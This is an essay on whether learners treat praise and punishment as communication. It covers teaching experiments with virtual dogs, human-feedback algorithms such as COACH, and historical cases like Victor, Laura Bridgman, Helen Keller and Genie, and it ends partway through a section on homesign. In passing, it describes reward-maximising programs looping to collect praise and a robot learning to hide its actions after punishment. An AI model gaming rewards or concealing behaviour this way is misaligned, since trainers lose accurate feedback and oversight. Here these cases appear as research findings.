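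A teacher who expected the first kind of dog could give −3 for a step back, or reward only the arrival. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a general method. In its simplest form, each position gets a number from the teacher, such as 0, 2, 4 and 6 on the way to the door, and the dog earns the change in that number. The dog then gains 2 for a step forward and loses 2 for a step back, so every round trip adds up to zero.

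Loops are therefore a clue to what kind of learner a teacher has in mind. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a path up one side and along the top to a house, without entering the four garden tiles. After each move, the teacher chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats.

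The researchers compared two models of the learner. A *reward-maximising* learner adds up the feedback it expects from each action, usually counting later feedback for less, and chooses the action with the highest total. An *action-signalling* learner tries to work out which plan the teacher has in mind, where a plan gives one move for each tile:

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{feedback}) \propto P(\text{plan}) \times \prod_i P(\text{feedback}_i \mid \text{move}_i, \text{plan})$$

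The learner starts with a probability for each plan the teacher might have. One version began with 2,592 equally likely plans. After each response, the learner multiplies each plan's probability by the chance that a teacher with that plan would have responded that way. Praise for a move therefore favours all the plans that include it. The learner does not choose its moves to get more praise.

In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, and 36 of the people produced at least one profitable loop. Another 80 people used a scale with only physical responses, such as taps and biscuits, or only spoken ones. The type of response made almost no difference, since 36 of 40 people produced loops with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the spoken one.

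Next, people trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve no matter what its teacher did. Teachers gradually praised it less. Even so, Ho, Littman and colleagues found that 24 of 37 teachers gave the dog more reward than punishment when it walked a six-step loop through the garden after two perfect days. They first reported part of these data in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). In a longer version with 41 teachers and seven perfect days, the average net reward for this loop was no longer clearly above zero, although correct steps still earned praise.

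In the last experiments, 540 people trained programs, shown on screen as a dog or a four-year-old boy, that learned from their feedback. Teachers got all the programs to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting programs to the goal when those programs treated feedback as a signal of which actions were right. Reward-maximising programs often walked back and forth collecting praise, and their teachers did not cut that praise any faster than other teachers did. Programs that planned ahead to maximise reward were harder to train than those that learned by trial and error.

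The action-signalling model fits these teachers better, but not perfectly. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 belonged to a group that rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking the wrong way, which neither model predicted. Teachers might also produce loops because they do not think far ahead. A dog that cared only about its next treat would go straight through the door, so a teacher who imagined such a dog would see nothing wrong with +2 and −1. After the task, 35 of the 39 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. This suggests they did not think dogs were so short-sighted, though they may not have considered the question while teaching. The experiments show clearly that people are poor at designing incentives, but provide less direct evidence that people intend their rewards as messages.

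Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, tested more closely whether teachers think about what a learner believes. Their 243 participants saw 64 objects that differed in six features, such as shape and colour, and guided a learner to one target object by rating its choices from "very bad" to "very good". The learner was a program whose second choice had the right shape and whose third had the right shape and colour. Its fourth choice always had two correct features, but which two varied. One version kept the right shape, lost the right colour and gained the right pattern, while another lost both shape and colour but got two new features right.

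Both versions were equally far from the target, but on a scale from −2 to 2, teachers gave the first an average of −0.27 and the second −1.32. Sarin and Cushman suggest that teachers wanted to establish common ground before moving on, so they disliked seeing the learner abandon what they had already approved. A machine that took these ratings as measurements of the objects would wrongly conclude that one was much worse than the other.

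### Why treat praise as information

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that learners have good reason to treat social feedback as information. They distinguish how rewarding an experience is in itself from the *value* of an action, which is how much reward it can be expected to lead to. Opening a jar of honey has value because it leads to eating the honey, which is rewarding. A learner on its own has to discover this through experience, but a teacher may already know it. By praising the learner for opening the jar, the teacher can pass on that knowledge before the learner has tasted any honey.

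In one example, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to get praise, she has no reason to share when he is away. If she takes the praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile, his absence gives her no reason to stop, and she may keep sharing long enough to discover that it brings her friends. She might also come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. This matters because a child who took the praise only as advice could still give up sharing if it never led to anything she wanted.

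Treating feedback as information also lets a learner draw conclusions about things that nobody has praised or punished. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair that puts the kitchen counter and a shiny knife within reach, and his mother scolds him while he is still on the chair. If he realises that she objects to where his plan leads, he can conclude that the counter and the knife are forbidden too. To do this he has to guess what she thinks he is doing, whereas a learner that merely avoids scolding does not.

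This is mainly an argument about how feedback would work best. Ho and colleagues (2017) support it with evidence that children learn by interpreting what other people do, but they acknowledge that researchers had rarely tested the same abilities with praise and punishment.

Later studies show that adults expect punishment to work as a message. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expected harmless punishments that communicated something to be as effective as harmful ones, and sometimes preferred them. To separate the punishment from its message, Mott and Solomon (2025) asked people to predict how recipients who misunderstood their punishment would behave. Some recipients thought a punishment directed at them as people was directed at what they had done, and others made the opposite mistake. People's predictions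 depended on what the recipients believed, not on which punishment they had received.

What people learn from feedback also depends on who gives it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) modelled how observers use a punishment to judge both the act and the authority's motives in *What people learn from punishment*. MIT's *Learning from punishment* reports that, in the experiments, people's earlier beliefs about the authority and the act affected how much a punishment changed their minds. For example, someone who trusts a head teacher may conclude from a detention that the offence was serious, while someone who thinks she is biased may only become surer of her bias.

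A harmless punishment may not change someone's behavior, even if people expect it to. A harmless reprimand would probably have little effect on someone who didn't care what the punisher thought. It also matters that praise is pleasant. Ho and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that if praise and scolding were arbitrary signals, scolding could just as easily mean "right". Someone who enjoys praise and dislikes being scolded already has a good clue to what each means, unlike the learner who had to work out whether "blip" or "blop" meant yes.

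### Programs for human teachers

Computer scientists had already run into reward loops when they let people train machines. One solution was to make the machine choose actions based only on the next response it expects. This prevents loops, but Ho and colleagues note that it also stops the machine from generalising usefully to later actions.

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues noted that some trainers mostly praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mostly punish mistakes and ignore correct actions. Their program estimates a trainer's habits so that it can learn from silence. Suppose a trainer praises 90% of correct actions but punishes only 10% of wrong ones, and otherwise does nothing. She is silent after 10% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones, so her silence multiplies the odds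 that the action was wrong by nine. A program that only collected rewards would count the same silence as zero.

The best-known algorithm in this line of work is COACH, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They found that people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner has been behaving. Teachers praise a beginner for something they would take for granted from an expert. COACH therefore treats feedback as an estimate of an action's *advantage*:

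$$\text{advantage} = \text{value of this action} - \text{average value of what the learner would have done}$$

If the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the right action has an advantage of 0.5 for a learner that chooses it half the time, but only 0.1 for one that chooses it nine times in ten. This would explain why people praised the improving dog less over time, though not why they were still praising its correct steps after a week of perfect days. COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, but doesn't try to maximise positive feedback. The researchers used it to train a wheeled robot. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues later combined it with neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), and trained simple behaviours in the computer game Minecraft from images of the screen.

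A similar issue arises when people compare two pieces of behaviour, as they do in RLHF. Suppose two video clips show cars using the same amount of fuel, one driving towards its destination and the other away from it, and neither arrives before the clip ends. If the cars lose reward only for using fuel, both have earned the same reward so far, but most people would prefer the first. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022) that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available. Regret predicted people's choices better than the reward in each clip did. A developer who assumes that people add up rewards could misread what they want, even if the people comparing the clips make no mistakes.

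### Instructions and descriptions

People rarely have to teach with rewards alone, and when they can speak, they have to choose what to say. In the mushroom study by Sumers and colleagues, whether an instruction or a description worked better depended on whether the forager would later have to choose alone. Suppose a patch contains a green spotted mushroom, a plain green one and a blue spotted one. The instruction "Pick the green spotted one" settles the choice in that patch, but the forager still doesn't know whether colour or spots matter more, which it would need to know in another patch with only plain green and blue spotted mushrooms. The description "Blue is worth −2" helps it avoid blue mushrooms in every patch, but leaves it to choose between the two green ones in the first.

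The human speakers in that study chose much as this reasoning predicts. The pragmatic listener could also work out what they valued from a mixture of instructions and descriptions, so an instruction can still be useful after the forager has carried it out. But a listener can learn about other patches from an instruction only by thinking about why the speaker gave it.

Lin, Fried and colleagues studied this with a flight-booking task in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022). Suppose a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", which is also the cheapest. Booking it follows her instruction but doesn't show whether she cares about the airline or the price. Her words provide more evidence, because if she had cared mainly about price, she could have asked for the cheapest flight. Lin and colleagues' program infers preferences from both the flight a speaker wants and the words she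 chooses. It predicted people's preferences among new flights better than a program that first turned the words into a choice of flight and then used only that choice. Like the listeners in the mushroom study, it already had the relevant vocabulary, so its success is weak evidence that a machine must understand instructions first.

### What parents correct

*Derivational Complexity and Order of Acquisition in Child Speech* (Brown and Hanlon, 1970) tested whether parents use praise to teach language, using recordings of three children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, at home with their parents. The parents' approval mostly depended on whether what the child said was true, with little regard for grammar. Eve's mother accepted "Her curl my hair" because she was curling Eve's hair. A parent rejected the grammatical "There's the animal farmhouse" because the building was a lighthouse. Brown and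 Hanlon found it ironic that children raised this way grow into adults who speak grammatically but are not especially truthful.

This supports part of Sellars's account of language learning. Parents who approve of a true remark also approve of its words, just as the trainers in his account approve when a child calls a tomato red. But if approval doesn't depend on grammar, it can't teach children the grammar of "she's curling my hair".

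Other researchers looked for subtler kinds of correction. In *Brown & Hanlon Revisited* (1984), Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman found that mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 20% of their children's ungrammatical sentences, often with changes, and about 12% of their grammatical ones. A repetition therefore multiplies the odds that the sentence was ungrammatical by only about 1.7 (20/12). Marcus argued in *Negative Evidence in Language Acquisition* (1993) that such signals are too unreliable to explain how children stop making mistakes. He estimated that a child would have to say the same wrong sentence about 85 times to be confident it was wrong.

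Chouinard and Clark replied in *Adult Reformulations of Child Errors as Negative Evidence* (2003) that counting repetitions misses what makes them useful. They studied five children, three learning English and two learning French, and looked at cases where an adult rephrased what the child meant in conventional language. In one, a boy said he wanted "butter mine". His father offered to "put butter on it", and the boy then said he needed "butter on it". Adults rephrased mistaken sentences much more often than correct ones, and the children often took up the correction.

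A reformulation shows the child what to say instead, so it conveys far more than "wrong". But the child must recognise that his father is expressing the same meaning in different words. Otherwise he would hear only a new sentence. Even if he uses the correction in his next sentence, he may not have learned it permanently. The dispute is about whether children need correction to learn grammar, and neither side claims that praise and scolding are enough.

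### Rewards for helping

In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello found that giving children toys for helping made them less likely to help later. An adult dropped things and could not reach them, and children who handed them back received a toy, praise or nothing. In a second phase, when nobody got anything for helping, the children who had received toys helped only about half the time, while those who had received praise or nothing helped more than four times in five. This suggests that children do not treat rewards simply as goods to collect, because if they did, the toys should have made them help more.

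One explanation is that a child who gets a toy for helping may conclude that people help in order to get toys, while praise suggests no such thing. Even a material reward would then be a kind of message. Another possibility is that the children were disappointed when the toys stopped. Losing a reward should by itself only return helping to its usual level, but disappointment could push it lower without any message. Disappointment would also explain why praise did no harm, if the children cared less about praise than about toys.

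Experiments with other ages and tasks have had mixed results. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (2016), Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello found the same pattern in three-year-olds. Children who had received material rewards for sharing later shared less than those who had received praise or nothing. In *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants* (2017), Dahl, Satlof-Bedrick and colleagues found that encouragement and praise made infants just over a year old help more but had no such effect on somewhat older ones. Feedback may therefore help children start helping and have less effect once they are willing to help anyway. Parents encourage their children long before any experiment, so these studies can't show how helping would develop without feedback.

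### What infants expect of communication

By 20 months children know many words, so younger infants are a better test of whether treating signals as messages depends on language. In *Do 6-Month-Olds Understand That Speech Can Communicate?* (2014), Vouloumanos, Martin and Onishi showed infants a woman who repeatedly chose one of two objects. Later she could not reach them, but a second person could. When the woman said a made-up word, the infants looked longer if the second person gave her the object she had not chosen, as if surprised. They did not do this when she coughed. The infants could not have known the word, but they seemed to expect the second person to learn from it what the woman wanted.

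Slightly older children can also tell deliberate pointing from accidental pointing. In *One-Year-Olds Comprehend the Communicative Intentions behind Gestures in a Hiding Game* (2005), Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello hid a toy in one of two containers. From 14 months, children could find it when an adult pointed to the right container while looking at them. They did no better than chance when her finger pointed the same way but she was absent-mindedly looking at her hand. The children must therefore have used something besides the direction of her finger, such as her attention to them.

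Some psychologists believe that infants are born ready to notice when someone is addressing them. Senju and Csibra supported this view in *Gaze Following in Human Infants Depends on Communicative Signals* (2008), finding that six-month-olds looked where an adult looked if she had first made eye contact or spoken to them in the tone people use with babies, but not if an animation had only drawn their attention to her face. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues challenged it in *Is Ostension Any More than Attention?* (2014), finding that infants also followed an adult's gaze after she had shivered, which attracts attention without addressing anyone. The infants in the first study might have followed the adult's gaze because she had their attention, without understanding that she wanted to communicate.

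The evidence is stronger for one-year-olds, who use communicative cues in several tasks. Ho and colleagues (2017) also cite a study in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, then did what she had been trying to do. A child who can infer what an adult intends could learn much more from "well done" than a learner that only counts how often it is praised.

A six-month-old has already spent half a year with people who talk to her, feed her and respond when she cries. Her expectations of speech could be innate, or she could have learned them because responding to people brings comfort and food. If she learned them this way, reward might teach a learner to look for messages, at least if the learner has a human infant's brain. Researchers cannot separate these two explanations by studying infants in talking families, which is one reason to look at children who grew up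 without a usable language around them.

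## Case reports of people who met language late

A few people have reached late childhood or adulthood without a usable language and then met a teacher who wrote down what happened. Several teachers used rewards such as milk, cake or a pat on the head, so their accounts describe what a person without words can learn from feedback. Each account concerns one person, and the teacher was usually the main witness.

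### Victor's word for milk

In 1799 three hunters in southern France caught a boy of eleven or twelve who had been living in the woods on acorns and roots. He had lacked company and care, probably for years, and a long scar on his neck suggested someone had once tried to kill him. He could hear, but he attended only to sounds that mattered to him. He turned round if someone quietly shelled a walnut, yet he ignored voices and even gunshots. Jean Itard, a doctor at the Paris institution for deaf children, named him Victor and tried to educate him. *Mémoire et rapport sur Victor de l'Aveyron* combines Itard's reports on that attempt from 1801 and 1806.

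Itard hoped that Victor would learn to speak out of need. When Victor was thirsty, Itard held up water and called out "eau", but the boy only waved his arms and hissed. Itard then tried milk. On the fourth day Victor said "lait", but only after Itard had given up and poured the milk. He said it again when Itard poured more as a reward. Itard was delighted at first, then realised that a word spoken after the milk had arrived was an exclamation of pleasure and not a request. Victor went on using it that way, mostly while he was drinking.

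Itard's next attempt used metal letters. He spelled LAIT on a board, and Victor's carer, Madame Guérin, read it and brought a cup of milk. Victor then had to arrange the letters himself before he could drink. About a week after the first of these lessons, he put the four letters in his pocket, went to the house where he had milk every day, and spelled the word on a table. Itard ended his account of the lessons in the 1801 report with this scene, which he presented as strong evidence that Victor understood how the word was related to the thing.

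By 1806 Itard had tested this and changed his mind. When he delayed breakfast, Victor grew hungrier but did not spell the word until the cup appeared. When Itard took the cup away mid-meal and locked it in a cupboard, Victor did not spell the word at all. Itard concluded that Victor spelled the word mechanically before being fed. The scene with the letters in Victor's pocket fits this conclusion too, since he was going to a place where he always got milk.

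Victor had no trouble asking for milk without words. He carried a wooden bowl in his pocket and held it out. If he wanted a ride in a wheelbarrow, he led someone to it, put the handles in their hands and sat down inside. When visitors bored him, he gave them their hats, gloves and canes and pushed them gently towards the door.

Victor also understood other people's gestures. Itard chose a comb, an object for which Victor and his carer had no sign, then ruffled his own hair and showed Victor his untidy head. Victor brought the comb. He could therefore recognise that someone wanted something from him, and work out what it was, when he still spelled "lait" only as part of a routine. He had not yet learned that he could use the word to ask for milk, as he did with a wooden bowl.

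### One book or any book

Itard started again with simpler objects, such as a pen, a key and a knife, each lying on a card with its name. Victor learned to fetch an object, even from another room, when Itard pointed to its name on a list. At first he ran so he would not forget the word.

One day Itard secretly locked the door and asked for things that were also in the study where they were standing. Victor saw a stick, a brush and a knife but touched none of them. When Itard asked for the book, Victor looked at one, began to reach for it, and searched Itard's face for approval. Itard kept his face blank, and Victor decided that it was the wrong book and kept looking. When Itard produced one exactly like the book in Victor's own room, Victor seized it at once.

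Victor had taken "livre" to mean one particular book. Itard had always used the same objects, so Victor couldn't tell from his approval whether the word meant "this book" or "any book". The owner's praise in the kitchen was ambiguous in the same way, since it could have been rewarding either tidiness or pleasing the owner. Itard kept his face blank, which was a useful precaution because a pupil who can read his teacher's expression may succeed without reading the word.

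Itard then taught Victor to group objects by their uses, and Victor now applied names too broadly. He called a newspaper "livre" (book) and brought a razor when Itard asked for a knife. Itard told him to cut his bread with the razor, but the blade would not stay firm. Itard then showed him how a razor is properly used. After that, Victor matched the word for knife only with the knife.

Later, Itard paired verbs and nouns without checking whether they made sense. When he wrote "tear stone", Victor broke the stone with a hammer. For "cut cup", Victor dropped the cup so that it broke. For "eat broom", he could find no better verb, so he changed the noun and ate a piece of bread. Nobody had rewarded him for these responses before, so they are much better evidence that he could understand a written instruction than a correct answer to a familiar label would be. He also learned to write requests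 and to understand written ones. He never learned to speak, and Itard gave up after more than a year of training him to imitate movements of the mouth.

### Punishment and justice

Itard also used punishment, sometimes cruelly. When Victor kept throwing his lesson cards on the floor and having violent fits, Itard held him head down out of a fourth-floor window for a few seconds. Victor then picked up the cards and put them back, slowly and rather badly, and lay on his bed crying. He resisted lessons less afterwards, but this is weak evidence that he understood their purpose.

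Theft is a clearer example of how punishment can teach the wrong thing. At first, Victor took food openly. After Itard caught and punished him, Victor began to steal secretly. The robot that hid cups behind the sofa would have learned the same lesson. Itard then had people take Victor's food and empty his pockets, and the stealing stopped. But Itard could not tell whether Victor now thought stealing was wrong or only feared losing more food.

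To find out, Itard punished him for doing well. After two hours of good work, when Victor expected praise, Itard scattered his books and cards and dragged him towards a dark closet that had once been his prison. Victor had always submitted to this punishment when he had done something wrong. This time he braced himself against the doorframe, fought, and bit Itard's hand. Itard was overjoyed and called the bite proof that Victor had a sense of justice.

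Despite the contrast with earlier punishments, a learner with no idea of justice might have resisted too. Victor had learned which behaviour led to the closet and which led to praise, so this punishment broke a pattern he relied on and denied him a reward he expected. Itard tried this once, and never tested whether Victor objected when somebody else was punished undeservedly. Victor's own disappointment would not have explained that objection as easily.

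Another episode suggests that Victor could learn from what a reaction meant, even when daily correction had failed. One of his jobs was to lay the table, and while Madame Guérin's husband was ill elsewhere, Victor still set a place for him. People removed it every day, but he kept putting it back. On the day the husband died, Victor set the place again and saw Madame Guérin's distress. He took the plate and cutlery away himself and never laid them out again. Itard was unsure whether Victor understood why she was grieving or only that he had upset her.

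### Laura Bridgman's labels

Laura Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, lost her sight and hearing, and most of her smell and taste, to an illness at about age two. She learned to knit and sew a little by following her mother around the house and feeling what her mother's hands were doing. In 1837, when she was nearly eight, Samuel Gridley Howe brought her to the school for the blind that he directed in Boston.

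Howe pasted labels with raised letters on spoons, keys and other objects, then gave Laura Bridgman loose copies. She learned to put each loose label on the right object, and he patted her on the head when she did. In *Biography of Laura Bridgman*, he recalled that she did this by imitation and memory, only for approval, much as a clever dog learns tricks. Next she learned to build the words from separate letters. Then, in his account, she suddenly realised that she could make a sign for something in her own mind and show it to another mind, and he thought he could almost identify the moment this happened.

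Howe's earlier account, *Laura Bridgman* (1838), written about three months into the lessons, describes her moving from labels to letters to finger spelling without a sudden change between them. Even at the label stage, she did more than match labels to objects. If Howe gave her the word "key" and she found no key on the table, she would feel her way to the door and put the label on the key there. Victor had failed a similar test with his book. The sudden change may still have happened, but the label lessons look less mechanical in the earlier account than in the later one.

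Howe also wrote in 1838 that he could not tell whether she had any sense of right and wrong beyond knowing what others would approve or reprove. She would not eat an apple or a piece of cake she found unless someone signed that she could. So she already understood a sign giving permission, one of a set of natural signs she had begun to develop herself. Howe considered building on those signs but chose to teach her English words instead.

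Howe had reasons to present her as a success. According to the Disability History Museum's introduction to his report, he wanted to use her case to argue against the Calvinist belief that people are born sinful and to promote gentler schooling. His public accounts were selective and rarely mentioned her difficulties.

### Helen Keller before the well

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. She was six and had a loving but indulgent family when Anne Sullivan came to Alabama to teach her in March 1887. Sullivan described the lessons in letters to a friend, which the American Foundation for the Blind reproduces in *Chapter III. Education*.

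Keller was already communicating on the day she met Sullivan. She found a keyhole in Sullivan's bag, made the sign of turning a key, and pointed to the bag. Sullivan pointed to a trunk and to herself, then made Keller's own sign for eating. Keller ran downstairs and told her mother in gestures that a trunk held sweets for Keller. She used no conventional language to tell her mother about something neither of them could touch.

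Sullivan began by spelling "doll" into Keller's hand, and Keller copied the letters. But when Sullivan held on to the doll until Keller spelled the word again, Keller thought Sullivan was taking it away and became furious. Cake worked better, because Keller spelled the word quickly and got the cake. The next day Sullivan gave her a sewing card and began to teach her "card". Keller spelled the first two letters, stopped, made her sign for eating, and pushed Sullivan towards the door to fetch cake. Sullivan thought the letters had only reminded Keller of the earlier lesson. Still, Keller had made her request clear with her own sign.

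Keller later agreed, in *The Story of My Life* (1903), that she had been copying, moving her fingers in "monkey-like imitation" without knowing that words existed. She learned to spell "pin", "hat", "cup" and several other words this way. About a month after the lessons began, Sullivan took her to a pump and spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Keller recalled understanding then that the movements meant what she was feeling, and that everything had a name.

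Sullivan's letter of 5 April, written that day, describes a less abrupt change. It also describes Keller as startled and transformed, and she learned about thirty new words within hours. But that morning, before they went to the pump, Keller had asked for the name of water by pointing to it and patting Sullivan's hand, her usual way of asking for names. She confused "mug" and "milk" with drinking. Itard had suspected a similar confusion in Victor, for whom "lait" might have meant the milk, the cup and his desire for milk all at once. At the pump, Sullivan was trying to help Keller distinguish the liquid from the mug and the act of drinking.

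Keller also had some language to build on. She had learned the word "water" before her illness, and she remembered that she kept making a sound for it afterward. She wrote that she had smashed a doll without regret earlier that day, and felt sorry for the first time when she came back from the pump and tried to put the pieces together. Keller herself warned that fact and fancy looked alike in her earliest memories, and she was writing some fifteen years later, after hearing her own story many times.

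### Ildefonso and the imaginary student

Susan Schaller met a 27-year-old deaf Mexican man, whom she called Ildefonso, in a reading class for deaf adults. He could see and had lived and worked among other people, but nobody had taught him a language. Schaller told his story in her 1991 book *A Man Without Words*.

When Susan Schaller signed "Hello, my name is Susan" to Ildefonso, he tried to copy it. This surprised her, as she explains in Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* (2010), because someone who knew another sign language would not have repeated her greeting. Ildefonso had survived partly by copying people around him. He kept copying her signs for several days and seemed to take them as commands.

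Schaller then stopped addressing him and instead taught the sign for "cat" to an imaginary student while he watched, until he suddenly understood that signs could stand for things. He began to cry. Later he carried a list of English words in his pocket and treated it with great care.

This case has little to do with reward, but it bears directly on whether a learner must first understand that someone is telling it what to do. Ildefonso apparently assumed from the beginning that Schaller was telling him what to do, and this may have held him back for a while. If he took every sign as an order, it was reasonable for him to copy it or look for something to do. Once Schaller was signing to somebody else, he had no order to obey and had to look for another reason for the sign. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the sequence of events.

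These accounts are hard to check independently of Schaller. Mackenzie's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *From Languageless Interaction to Enlanguaged Interaction* (1999), studies Ildefonso but relies mainly on Schaller's book. Ildefonso has said little about his life before language. Schaller reports that he calls it the dark time, and that when she asks about it, he mostly acts out how stupid he thinks he was.

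### Genie's silence

In 1970 California authorities found a thirteen-year-old girl whose father had kept her in a bedroom for most of her life, usually tied to a chair or confined in a crib. Researchers called her Genie. She could hear and see, but hardly anyone spoke to her, and her father beat her when she made a noise. The linguist Susan Curtiss, who worked with her for years, described her progress in a 1977 book.

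The beatings taught Genie to keep quiet but could not teach her anything to say. After her rescue she learned many words, used them to tell people things, and combined them into short strings, but she did not acquire full English grammar. She could also describe events from before she had words, including her father hitting her arm with a piece of wood.

Genie's case fits the view that grammar has to begin in early childhood, and many people have taken it as evidence for that. But she had also been malnourished, isolated and terrified, and nobody knows whether she had an intellectual disability from birth. The linguist Peter Jones argued that Curtiss's first account was more hopeful about Genie's grammar than Curtiss's later ones. On learning from feedback, the case mainly shows that punishment can suppress a behaviour without teaching an alternative.

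### Performance before understanding

According to their teachers, Victor, Bridgman, Keller and Ildefonso all produced or matched signs correctly before they used them as names. This supports the view that correct behaviour is poor evidence of understanding. Itard's tests with the delayed breakfast and the locked door are the best evidence, because they showed the difference between what Victor could do and what the lessons had led Itard to believe, and because the results went against Itard's published claim.

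A sudden change in behaviour can come from gradual learning, so the suddenness doesn't show that rewards taught only the tricks and something else brought the understanding. Suppose a child thinks it very unlikely that finger movements are names, with odds of 1,000 to 1 against, and each new pairing of movements and objects doubles the odds in favour. After five pairings she gives the idea a probability of about 3%, after ten about 50%, and after fifteen about 97%. Every pairing counts equally, yet she seems to change her mind over just a few words. If the insight came this way, the weeks of copying supplied the evidence for it. But the calculation assumes that she can already entertain the idea of a name, and Fodor thought every theory of learning had to make this assumption.

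The cases also can't show how far a learner would get starting with nothing but reward. Keller and Bridgman had families, and both had spent their first year and a half or more seeing and hearing. *The Genesis of Ideas In the Blind Deaf Mute* (1883) argued that memories from those years were essential, because there seemed to be no authentic case of anyone born deaf and blind who had developed far. A counterexample came in the 1890s, when Marie Heurtin, a French girl deaf and blind from birth, learned a language from nuns near Poitiers. But she too had a family, and the nuns did much more than reward her.

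Victor and Genie came closer to having no social life, but their deprivation damaged much more than their language. Philippe Pinel, a leading doctor of the time, thought Victor had always been mentally disabled, while Itard thought isolation had made him that way. Nobody knew what Victor had been like before he was abandoned, so his slow progress could not show who was right.

The surviving reports may also overrepresent sudden breakthroughs, because a teacher whose pupil improves slowly, or never gets past matching labels, has less reason to write a book. Fame can distort the accounts further. *Helen Keller. A Second Laura Bridgman* (1888), a report by Michael Anagnos, Howe's successor and son-in-law, helped to make Keller and Sullivan celebrities. Sullivan complained that newspapers had Keller "already talking fluently" after five weeks. John Albert Macy, who edited Sullivan's letters for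 publication, adds in the AFB text that she made slight changes to their wording. The letters are still useful evidence, but they are more reliable on small details that don't fit the popular story, such as Keller asking for names before the pump, than on the breakthrough at the pump, which readers most wanted to hear about.

### Memories of thinking without words

Teachers can describe only what a pupil did, but two deaf men later wrote about what they had thought as children. The psychologist William James used their recollections as evidence that thought does not need language.

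The first was Melville Ballard, who lost his hearing in infancy and later taught at a college for deaf students in Washington. He started school at nearly eleven. Two or three years before that, his father took him along on business trips, and Ballard recalled wondering during the rides how the world began. He saw a large old stump and asked himself whether the first man could have risen out of it, but rejected the idea because the stump had once been a tree, and the tree had come from something smaller. He also believed that the sun went into a hole in the west and travelled back through a tube in the earth.

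The second was Theophilus d'Estrella, a deaf artist and teacher in California, whose memories James published in 1892. D'Estrella recalled stealing small sums as a boy until he found he had taken a gold coin. The size of the theft frightened him, and he stopped. James saw this as moral thinking that had developed before d'Estrella had words for it.

Others at the time believed that unschooled deaf people could not have such thoughts. *On Thought without Words, and the Relation of Words to Thought* claimed that the signs these deaf people invented were unfit to express abstract ideas. In 1855, Peet criticised observers who made the opposite mistake. They saw untaught deaf people imitating worshippers in church and concluded that God must have revealed himself to them.

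Ballard wrote down, in English, a question that he said he had asked himself without any language. Wittgenstein wants to ask him whether he is sure the English correctly translates his wordless thought. He doesn't accuse Ballard of inventing the story or claim that his memory deceived him. He calls such recollections a strange phenomenon of memory, and does not know what we can conclude from them about the person's past.

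The doubt is strongest for the question "How came the world into being?" An adult who has learned to ask it may remember a vaguer childhood puzzlement as that question. The doubt is weaker for the tube in the earth. Ballard's school would have taught him that this idea was false, so he probably did not learn it there and most likely believed it as a boy. D'Estrella could easily have felt his fright over the coin without words, but it may not have been guilt. He could have known that adults punished thieves and feared a bigger punishment. Itard had the same uncertainty about Victor, and Howe had it about Bridgman.

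Both men had some means of communication before they learned a language. Ballard exchanged thoughts with his parents and brothers in gestures, mostly about everyday matters. His mother once pointed to the sky with a solemn look to tell him about a being who lived there, and he eagerly asked her whether it was the sun, the moon or a star. When he asked about thunder, one of his brothers pointed upwards and made a zigzag with his finger. His memories are therefore better evidence that a child can think and ask questions without a conventional language than that a child can do so without any signs.

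## Field studies of deaf people who made their own signs

When Ballard's brother explained thunder by pointing upwards and drawing a zigzag in the air, the two boys were using homesign. Many deaf people have relied on such gestures all their lives, and since the 1970s researchers have tested some of these people directly instead of depending on a teacher's diary or a childhood memory. Researchers can give the same task to several homesigners and to people who differ from them in a known way, such as hearing adults who never went to school. Most of the homesigners also grew up in caring families, so cruelty or isolation is a less likely explanation for what they cannot do than it was for Genie. But the samples are very small. Each study of Nicaraguan adults described below had only four homesigners, and researchers have studied some of the same people many times.

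### What homesigners invent

The American psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues studied deaf children whose hearing parents did not sign and who could not learn the speech around them, even with intensive training. *Creating a communication system from scratch* notes that these children still communicate, though one might expect them not to. They mime actions and mostly point at the people and things involved. According to *Language Acquisition*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, they make single gestures at 10 to 12 months and start combining them in their second year, about when hearing children do the same with words.

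The children combine gestures in a regular order. To tell someone to twist open a jar, a child might point at the jar, mime twisting, and then point at the person, giving "jar twist you". Hearing adults who gesture tend to follow the order of their spoken language, as in "you twist jar". Deaf children in the United States and Taiwan both put the person last, though they had never met. Homesigning children also distinguish nouns from verbs, and "that bird" from "bird", even when their parents' gestures do not. They also have gestures for "not" and for asking questions.

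Adults' signs are also independent of their families' gestures. Only one of four Nicaraguan mothers used a consistent order when describing events in gesture. For a man kissing a woman, she would gesture "man, woman, kiss". Her son signed "woman", paused, then signed "man, kiss", so he had not copied his order from her.

A sceptic could reply that researchers find grammar in these gestures because they already know what the homesigner is describing. One way to answer this is to test whether someone who doesn't know can understand the gestures.

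### Whether being understood built the system

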